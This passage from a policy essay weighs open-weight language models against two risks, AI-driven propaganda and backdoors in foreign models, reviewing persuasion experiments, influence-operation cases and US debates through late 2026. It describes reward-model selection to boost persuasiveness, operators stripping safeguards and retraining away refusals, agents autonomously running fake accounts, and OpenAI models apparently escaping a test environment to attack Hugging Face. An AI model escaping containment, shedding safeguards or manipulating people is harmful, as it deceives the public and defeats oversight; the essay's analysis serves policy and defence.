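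Nobody knows what percentage of influence operations becomes public, either for those using closed models or for self-hosted ones. If the figures were 30% for closed models and 3% for self-hosting, the six known closed-model cases and one known self-hosted case would suggest about 20 operations with closed models and 33 with open ones. But self-hosted operations could instead be more likely to become public. CopyCop's operator gave interviews about his methods, and small uncensored models may leave more mistakes in the text. If 60% of self-hosted operations became public, the one known case would suggest a total of only about two. With a single case, chance alone could also change the estimate severalfold.

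Selective publication also biases the evidence. OpenAI decides which cases to describe, and a provider that never publishes any will appear to have no propagandists among its customers. The Chinese operations of June 2026 included a campaign against data centres, which OpenAI's business depends on. That may help explain why the case got its own report, but it is no reason to doubt the case.

Cases also differ greatly in size. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five ChatGPT accounts that produced a small number of tweets and articles, while CopyCop produced 19,000 articles. A count of cases gives the two operations equal weight.

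Opponents of open release can't treat the CopyCop case as proof that many other operations use self-hosted models, nor can supporters treat the long list of ChatGPT cases as proof that open models hardly matter. The ChatGPT cases show that OpenAI catches some operators, but not how many it misses or how many continue with another model after being banned, so they don't prove that monitoring works either.

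Individual cases are more informative than the total. CopyCop shows that a state-backed network can run an open model for months without losing its audience. The ChatGPT cases show that some state-linked operators were still using a monitored service in 2026, even though capable open models had been free for years. Either they didn't expect to be caught, or they cared more about convenience.

In these cases, hosting the model also helped OpenAI learn about the operators, a benefit that the usual focus on bans leaves out. OpenAI worked out that Russians probably ran the Social Research Center because the operators had used ChatGPT to write about wages, hiring and firing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) drew on work reports that the Chinese operators had asked ChatGPT to polish. If these operators had hosted a model themselves, investigators would not have had this evidence. Open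 models may therefore add more risk by making it harder to find out who is behind propaganda than by increasing the amount of it.

A less biased record would start from operations that platforms or governments found without an AI company's help. Investigators would then try to identify the model used in each operation and report how often they could not.

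## Whether machine-written propaganda changes opinions

An influence operation can reach millions of people without changing anyone's mind. View counts can't measure persuasion, because nobody knows what the viewers would have thought without the propaganda. Experimenters estimate its effect by randomly choosing who receives it and comparing their opinions with those of people who didn't.

### From articles to conversations

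Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021 for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and used GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model, to write three articles on the topic of each. Respondents read articles on two topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

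Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim about it. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's versions. After a person discarded the two GPT-3 articles (out of 18) that missed the point, agreement among GPT-3's readers rose to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the original propaganda. With better-written prompts and only the best article on each topic, it reached 52.7%.

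The last figure is probably too high. The researchers picked the best of three articles using the same survey answers that produced the figure, and luck usually contributes to the top score among three. All the figures also come from questions asked straight after reading, which favors the articles. But this applies to both the human and machine articles, so the comparison between them is fair, and it agrees with what *Generative propaganda* later found for the DCWeekly site.

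Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest test of whether this matters. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, some open and some closed, about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. They could stop after two exchanges but averaged seven, over about nine minutes.

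The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

A 200-word message from GPT-4o raised the average rating by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with it raised the rating by about 10. These figures are changes in the average rating, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

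### Training to persuade

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than one might expect. If C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing power used to train two models, the fitted relationship is

gain in points = 1.59 · log₁₀(C₂/C₁)

so a model trained with ten times the computing power gains about 1.6 points, and one with a hundred times gains 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed their later training.

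Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning two Llama models on successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Using a second model, called a reward model, to choose replies added 2.3 points on average. They trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chat model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest.

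With this help, the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Model | Weights | Estimated computing power for training (Llama = 1) | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Open | 1 | About 6 |
| The same, with the reward model | Open | 1 | About 9 |
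| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Closed | 51 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Closed | 51 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 280 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | Closed | 620 | 9.1 |

(The Llama figures come from a different round of experiments than the others, so small differences between them mean little.)

This result is the most relevant to open release, but the small Llama model relied on a reward model that the researchers had made by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. A propagandist who wanted to avoid OpenAI's notice would have to build the reward model from an open model. That is probably feasible, but the experiment didn't test it.

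The propagandist would also need data on which conversations had changed people's minds. Paying people £12 an hour for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, not counting time spent on survey questions. A state agency could afford that, but a small group would probably need someone else's data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supports this research, doesn't let researchers share most of the transcripts from a later study, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

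The method does not require open weights either. The researchers used it on GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, where it had a smaller effect, perhaps because those models' replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from. Someone using it with a closed model would have to request a dozen versions of every political message, which the provider could notice.

### More facts, and more false ones

Across these experiments, models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

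The extra claims were less reliable. A model that had done well in a comparison with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of all claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also made the Llama models slightly less accurate.

This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better, because when the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on this study and a related one in *Nature*, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones, which wouldn't hinder a propagandist unless the audience noticed the false claims.

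### Voters, debaters and petitions

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested opinions that people hold more firmly. Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. Another experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

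More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), a Scaling Laws podcast interview with Rand, gives a range of 3 to 10 points for people who opposed the model's candidate. These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements, and Lin and colleagues still detected about a third of the effect more than a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, note that the models made less accurate claims when they argued for right-wing positions.

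Models released since then have been more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue for the same positions in text conversations with strangers. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. After about eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, although the improvement could be due to chance.

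The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were almost completely unable to detect false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

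In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, most of them ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

Propagandists may care more about people's actions than their survey answers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

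The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other, though with so few versions to compare, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Perhaps more usefully, opinions changed most among people who didn't already support the cause, whereas the rise in signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign that tries to rouse its own supporters could therefore have an effect that doesn't show up in opinion surveys.

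### From a paid conversation to a feed

Someone scrolling through a social media feed has no reason to spend nine minutes arguing with a stranger. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build their analysis on an older distinction in political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments measure acceptance, because the researchers have paid for the participants' attention. In an actual campaign,

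average effect on the target audience = share who engage × effect on those who do

If fake accounts approach a million people, 1% of those people hold a full conversation, and the conversation moves their opinions by 10 points, the average shift across the million is 0.1 points. If the effect fades as it did in the September follow-up, about 0.015 points remain ten months later. The 1% is only an assumption, but doubling the number of people who engage would raise the average shift as much as doubling the model's persuasiveness.

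Chen and colleagues compared Claude chatbots with political videos in two experiments with more than 10,000 people in total. The chatbots were about as persuasive as a three-minute video and no better than real campaign advertisements. The researchers estimated that, including the cost of getting voters' attention, persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. They still didn't think chatbots posed a substantial threat, because a campaign can buy millions of advertisement views much more easily than it can start millions of conversations.

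*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has since changed the comparison with advertisements. It tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. This raises the second term in the formula but does not change the first.

Other features of the experiments matter less or have mixed implications. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas people approached by a fake account would not. But Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between participants whose chatbot presented itself as a human and those whose chatbot presented itself as an AI. Message length matters more. Replies on social media are usually nearer to the debaters' 54 words than to the AI's 294, and at that length the AI lost its advantage over expert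 humans, though it would still be much cheaper.

The experiments could also understate the effect of a real campaign, since most measure a single conversation and a propagandist can return to the same person for months. Researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or fade each time.

Some campaigns don't aim to persuade. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses a study of false stories about President Zelensky spread by the Russian operation Storm-1516. The Clemson University researchers who ran the study think Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, so they followed the stories through social media and into Google searches. If they are right, measuring agreement before and after a conversation is the wrong way to test whether these operations work.

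### The case that demand is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because supply never limited how much misinformation people consumed. False stories were already cheap to make, free to read and far more plentiful than anyone could use, yet the average internet user sees very little misinformation. A small, very active group consumes most of it. Its members differ from other users in wanting it, often because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions. More false articles won't increase the number of such people or the time they have to read.

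They apply similar reasoning to quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved propaganda. Journalists can also use AI to make reliable news more appealing. Because reliable news is so much more common than misinformation, the authors estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news before misinformation gained the advantage.

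The argument has held up well for articles and posts. It is consistent with cost estimates for influence operations, in which writing may be a small part of the budget, and with the small audiences of most operations OpenAI has exposed. Simon and Altay have since applied it to elections in *Generative AI and elections*. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve.

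The argument by Simon and colleagues is weaker in other respects. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and several of the operations known since then targeted other countries. Small groups can also be heavily exposed even when average exposure is low, and those groups may matter if the goal is harassment or a protest. Most importantly, Simon and colleagues mention in a footnote that chatbots might one day form relationships with people on social media and then feed them misinformation, a possibility they set aside as speculative in 2023.

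### Swarms of agents

That footnote describes roughly what other researchers now fear. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

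They give the Russian campaign on Twitter around the 2016 American election, which people ran by hand, as an example of what swarms might improve on. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm could instead map a social network, join many separate communities and test which messages work in each.

The main danger they describe is false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others around them seem to think. If hundreds of apparently unconnected people in different communities express the same view and like one another's posts, a reader may take this as independent evidence, even if no single post is persuasive. The likes and replies may also lead a platform's ranking software to show the posts to more people.

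This is a real answer to the supply argument because it concerns distribution and not just the amount of text. People's attention is still limited, though, and a swarm still needs accounts that survive a platform's checks. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and don't measure a swarm's effect on real people. The simulated campaigns in *IO Factory* involved up to 100,000 agents but no real people.

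In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the *New York Times* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). According to American officials and security researchers, hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false posts. In most cases, the operators had switched off safeguards that would normally have prevented this.

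If that is accurate, agents have begun to take over creating accounts, which earlier estimates treated as expensive human work. But opening an account is easier than keeping it or getting anyone to read it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

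### What this says about open models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns language models in general. The GPT-3 experiment and the contest with debaters both used closed models, so neither can show what open release adds. The study in *Science* compared open and closed models directly, and the gap was modest. Llama's effect with the reward model was 9 points, about three quarters of the 11.8 points for the best version of GPT-4o. All else being equal, a propagandist who lost access to GPT-4o could make up the difference with Llama by holding about 30% more conversations.

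That estimate uses models from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the strongest open models of 2026, and both open and closed models have improved since. The gap may be small, because persuasiveness rises slowly with model size and depends largely on instructions and later training that an operator can supply. Short social media messages would also prevent a more capable model from using its advantage in volume. Petition signing varied little between strategies and was broadly similar across models, which suggests that the choice of model matters even less when the aim is to get sympathisers to act.

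Because the gap in persuasiveness is small, closed providers can't do much to protect the public by withholding their most persuasive models. They would need other safeguards, such as detecting operations early. Open release probably adds little harm from single posts and articles, because their effect is limited by how many people read them. It could add more where an operation depends on long conversations or on agents that open accounts and coordinate. A provider would see thousands of linked sessions with false identities in its logs, but an operator who hosts the model avoids this monitoring. The campaigns in the *New York Times* report are a first sign that operators value avoiding it, though there is no evidence yet that those campaigns changed anyone's opinion.

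Closed models also carry a risk. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if a few companies own the most persuasive systems, those companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. Open models limit that power because a campaign that a provider refuses to serve can run its own model, but a propagandist can do the same.

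## How the two risks are argued over in release policy

Disputes over publishing model weights began with the fear that propagandists would use the models. In the United States, the debate has since come to focus more on what foreign developers might have put into them.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but at first published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse. It then released larger versions in stages, so that researchers could study each one before the next. Two researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the full model in August, so the delay could not have lasted much longer. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse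 so far".

The disputes of 2023 followed the leak of Meta's LLaMA. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that criminals could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised an open letter arguing that openness makes AI safer. Propaganda had become one of several concerns, along with hacking and biological weapons. That October, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open release.

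The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of that department, replied in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the marginal risk grew. A House task force reached a similar view in December. According to Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024), its members wanted Congress to monitor the risks and concentrate on demonstrable harms.

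In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged American developers to publish weights, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American models. But it also told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to examine Chinese models for backdoors and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

The argument intensified sharply in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than its American rivals. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes what followed. American officials accused Moonshot of training the model on output from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. They suggested emergency powers, a ban in government systems, warning letters and disclosure rules. In response, 179 AI companies, later joined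 by OpenAI, Google and Amazon, urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic, which didn't sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants rules against Chinese companies training their models on the output of American ones.

Many participants have money at stake. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an anonymous source who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. But companies that signed the letter may use open models or sell access to them.

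Backdoors are one reason for restricting Chinese models, but often not the main one. In July, officials talked mostly about stolen intellectual property. The other common complaints are hacking and economic dependence. A measure meant to punish copying won't necessarily protect against backdoors.

### Withholding weights from propagandists

The argument that developers should withhold weights because of propaganda has five steps:

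1. Language models make propaganda cheaper or more effective.
2. The provider of a closed model catches some propagandists and shuts them out.
3. A propagandist who downloads the weights has no provider to fear.
4. Each published model therefore adds propaganda that a provider would have prevented.
5. The harm from this is greater than the benefit of publishing.

OpenAI acted on this reasoning for nine months in 2019, and Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues discussed tighter access as a possible remedy in 2023. Few prominent participants in the 2026 disputes rely on it alone. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives hacking and bioweapons as the examples of what frightens people about open weights.

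The evidence supports the first three steps fairly well. Critics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier reject the fourth, because propagandists already had more text than they could get anyone to read. Defenders can reply that agents now open accounts and hold conversations as well as write, and that a provider's records help reveal who is behind a campaign. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much harm a provider's monitoring prevents. The fifth step also requires weighing propaganda against benefits as different as medical research and cheaper software, which would involve a good deal of guesswork.

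Olejnik and others argue that restriction comes too late because weights good enough for propaganda are already public. A rule about future releases would leave propagandists almost as well equipped as before. The best example is CopyCop, which apparently ran for months on a small, outdated version of Llama. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which favours some restrictions, also accepts that a ban can't recall copies of Kimi K3.

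Whether existing models are "good enough" for propaganda depends on the task. A small model can rewrite news articles, but it may not be able to run hundreds of fake accounts without supervision. The strongest open models are also harder to run. At half a byte per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop, while Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Withholding the next model of that size would mainly affect state agencies and well-funded companies, which are the propagandists best able to get access some other way.

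The effect of a restriction could also grow over time. Uren reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in July 2026, based mainly on hacking tests. If every country stopped publishing weights, that gap would widen each year, and propagandists would be left with increasingly old tools. Propagandists could use another country's models if only one country stopped. Each new release also strengthens the claim that it is too late to restrict open weights, even if a restriction could have prevented that release.

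Restricting a new model can protect people who haven't yet adopted it from a backdoor, even if other capable models are already in circulation. A propagandist can use any of those models, but a backdoor endangers only the people who use the model that contains it.

### Barring foreign weights, or trusting open ones

People who want to bar Chinese model weights because they may contain backdoors have to show that a developer could hide a backdoor, that buyers could not reliably find it, that the Chinese government could have one planted, that the damage would be serious, and that a ban would leave users with something safer.

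Experiments support the first two points. For the third, supporters rely on the Chinese government's legal power over companies, since no public evidence shows that it has ordered a backdoor. The United States has acted on such legal power alone before. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024. Regardless of how well the software worked, the department objected that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and that the software had privileged access to users' systems.

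The comparison with antivirus software is imperfect. An antivirus maker constantly sends out updates and can use them to attack a customer at any time. A downloaded model doesn't change, so a Chinese developer would have to plant the backdoor before release, without knowing exactly who would use the model. The developer would then need a way to deliver the trigger, or a trigger that appears naturally in the target's work.

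Opponents point out that nobody has publicly documented such a backdoor in a major open model, and that any developer could plant one. *Regulate, Don't Ban* calls it protectionism to treat Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as safe. Supporters can answer that a lack of discoveries means little when the tests are poor. Both sides have a point, which makes the decision depend on what is at stake in a particular use. Leaving other considerations aside, avoiding a foreign model makes sense when

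(p_f − p_a) · H > C

Here p_f is the probability that the foreign model causes serious harm through a backdoor, p_a is the same probability for the alternative, H is the cost of that harm, and C is the extra cost of the alternative. Suppose switching costs $500,000. For a customer service tool where the worst outcome would cost $50 million, switching is justified only if the foreign model is at least one percentage point more likely to cause that outcome. For software in a power grid, where the harm might cost $5 billion, a difference of 0.01 percentage points is enough. Nobody knows these probabilities, but justifying a ban limited to sensitive uses takes far less evidence than justifying a general one.

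A ban based on origin would also miss some backdoors, because a third party can add one to a copy of Llama as easily as to a copy of Qwen.

Supporters of open release often argue nearly the opposite, that open weights are safer because users can inspect, freeze and retrain them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* concedes that these models can run entirely on American hardware, so that no data goes to China and nobody in Beijing can alter a model in use. But it considers this insufficient because the models are so complex.

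Freezing the weights is the most dependable of these protections, although it also preserves any existing backdoor. Inspection is much weaker because scanners miss a lot, and retraining is in between.

This argument is strongest when the developers of the open and closed models are equally trustworthy, because the customer of a closed model can do almost none of these checks. It is weaker when the customer trusts the closed model's developer but not the open model's, because the extra checks may not make up for the difference in trust.

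A ban on Chinese models would have taken away the model Hugging Face used in July 2026 to analyse an attack on its systems by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. Uren writes that the company first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the providers couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

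Against propaganda these advantages are no help, because propagandists can freeze and retrain models too.

### When a safeguard against one risk adds to the other

If American companies stopped publishing weights to keep them from propagandists, some of their other users would pay for a closed model. Those who can't afford one, or who need to keep data on their own machines, would probably choose an open model from a developer they trust less.

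Suppose the chance of a harmful backdoor is *q* in an American model, open or closed, and *p* in the less trusted one. If a share *s* of the users switch to the less trusted model and the rest switch to a closed American one, their average risk becomes

(1 − s) · q + s · p

With illustrative values of 1 in 10,000 for *q*, 1 in 1,000 for *p* and 30% for *s*, the risk nearly quadruples, from 0.01% to 0.037%. Propagandists, meanwhile, could keep using Llama or switch to the same Chinese models as everyone else.

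Hedlin makes a broader version of this argument, warning that an American retreat would leave the world with Chinese models that are easier to misuse. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) argues that this is already happening, because American companies publish weights irregularly and developers can't plan around their releases. CNAS's *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) reports that Chinese models grew from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% a year later. These figures show that Chinese models spread while American companies published few strong alternatives, but not how many users would switch back if American companies published more, since price and quality also matter.

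CopyCop probably used an American model, so a programme that produces better American open models would also give propagandists better tools. The additional harm is probably small while equally capable Chinese weights are available, but it isn't zero. Which developers count as trusted also depends on the user. For a company in Malaysia or Brazil, American and Chinese developers are both foreign, and the company may benefit more from having more choice than from any particular country's leadership.

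### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They also received classified briefings, and part of the report is classified.

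Most of the evidence from the three companies concerns how far Chinese models have spread into ordinary business. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day and to summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common the models are. The public learned that Anysphere's Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model only because an independent developer identified it.

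Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites House report figures showing that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading model hub. The report also says that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese models.

The chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies whose cheap equipment spread through American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that models are harder to trace than radio equipment because companies can rename them and build them into other products. The Composer 2 example supports this. But DoorDash's estimates suggest that many models are easier to replace. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, and said it could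 switch models in most of its other uses almost immediately.

The report contains much less about the two risks. Its five main findings do not include the discovery of a backdoor or of propagandists running Chinese models themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, it cites independent researchers as evidence of suspicious behaviour, because they found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* relies on CrowdStrike's version of that claim, and the Manhattan Institute also cites evidence that the code several models write depends on who the user is. Repetition in policy papers can make such a finding look better established than it is. The Tibet result at the centre of CrowdStrike's study may be partly or wholly due to chance.

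The evidence on safeguards is clearer. According to the report, someone cut the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM, from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Removing safeguards matters most for hacking. Many propagandists wouldn't need to pay for retraining, since small models write partisan posts without it.

The committees also acknowledge that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, though it doesn't stop a model from writing bad code.

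The report's 12 recommendations come under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley (2026) lists the main ones in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen want an American open-weight programme, a standard for tracing where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and systematic tests of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and, unless a narrow waiver applies, from federal contract work.

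These recommendations are more restrained than the report's language. They let Airbnb and DoorDash keep using Qwen for ordinary business, which fits the weak evidence for backdoors reasonably well. They do little about propaganda, because the companies that buy software honestly are not the ones running fake accounts.

### Ways to build an American alternative

The House report is compatible with several kinds of American programme. Hedlin proposes that the government promise to pay developers tens of billions of dollars in total for open-weight models that meet set performance and safety standards. It would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the companies. Federal agencies that need to host models themselves would also favour buying secure American open models. The safety standard could require a developer to publish its training data or sign a record of the model's origin, which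 would help against tampering.

The Manhattan Institute prefers to offer leading American AI companies an antitrust exemption they want, which would let them cooperate against security threats and copying, if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. This would cost the government less, but it would work only if companies value the exemption enough to release models that compete with their own products.

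Both plans reduce backdoor risk indirectly, by giving users a model from a developer they have more reason to trust. An evaluation before release might also catch some accidental flaws. Neither plan restricts propagandists' access to the models.

### Tests, labels and purchasing rules

Both Just Security articles want the government to test all capable models, open and closed, American and foreign, though the two sound like opposites. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would begin with quick, published evaluations and turn the results into standards. Companies would adopt these voluntarily at first, and federal contracts would later require them. Restrictions on particular developers or uses would come last, once test results could justify them. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, including tests of Chinese models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would instead allow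 any model that passed the tests into the American market, whatever its origin.

The two papers also propose testing for different things. *Regulate, Don't Ban* lists hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. A model could pass all three tests and still contain a backdoor that inserts mistakes for one customer, or repeat state propaganda in ordinary conversation. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* includes backdoors and political alignment, and describes both as measurable. Political alignment is measurable, but backdoors are only partly so, and current methods can't justify certifying that a model "contains no backdoor".

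*Regulate, Don't Ban* says authorities could withdraw an open model if later tests revealed a flaw, by ordering cloud companies to stop hosting it and software companies to stop selling products built on it. But late discoveries would do less to protect people who run their own copies.

Labels are cheaper, but on their own they show only where a model came from. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from 18 November, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb name the Chinese models they use on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models, without the need for a new ban. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes such labels as meaningless unless public test results accompany them.

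That objection is fair for a notice on a website, since a customer who reads "uses Qwen" can't tell whether there is anything to worry about. But a bill of materials is useful even without earlier tests. If researchers later discovered a backdoor in a model, every company with an accurate list could find out within hours whether it was affected. The list would have to identify the exact file, for example by its checksum, because a stranger's altered copy can have the same name as the original.

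Responsibility for testing is currently unclear. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Microsoft once announced it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but now says in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese ones, and leaves testing to customers. A purchasing rule can change this quickly, since a government department can refuse to buy a product until the seller provides evidence. Such a rule protects the government's own systems most, but it may also protect other customers if companies find it simpler to sell everyone the same version.

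### What governments have adopted

By early December 2026 governments had adopted few binding rules aimed at either risk. Reuters reported in November that American officials had stopped short of restricting Chinese AI companies, and that it was unclear whether the disclosure plan had much support. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what Americans may export to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

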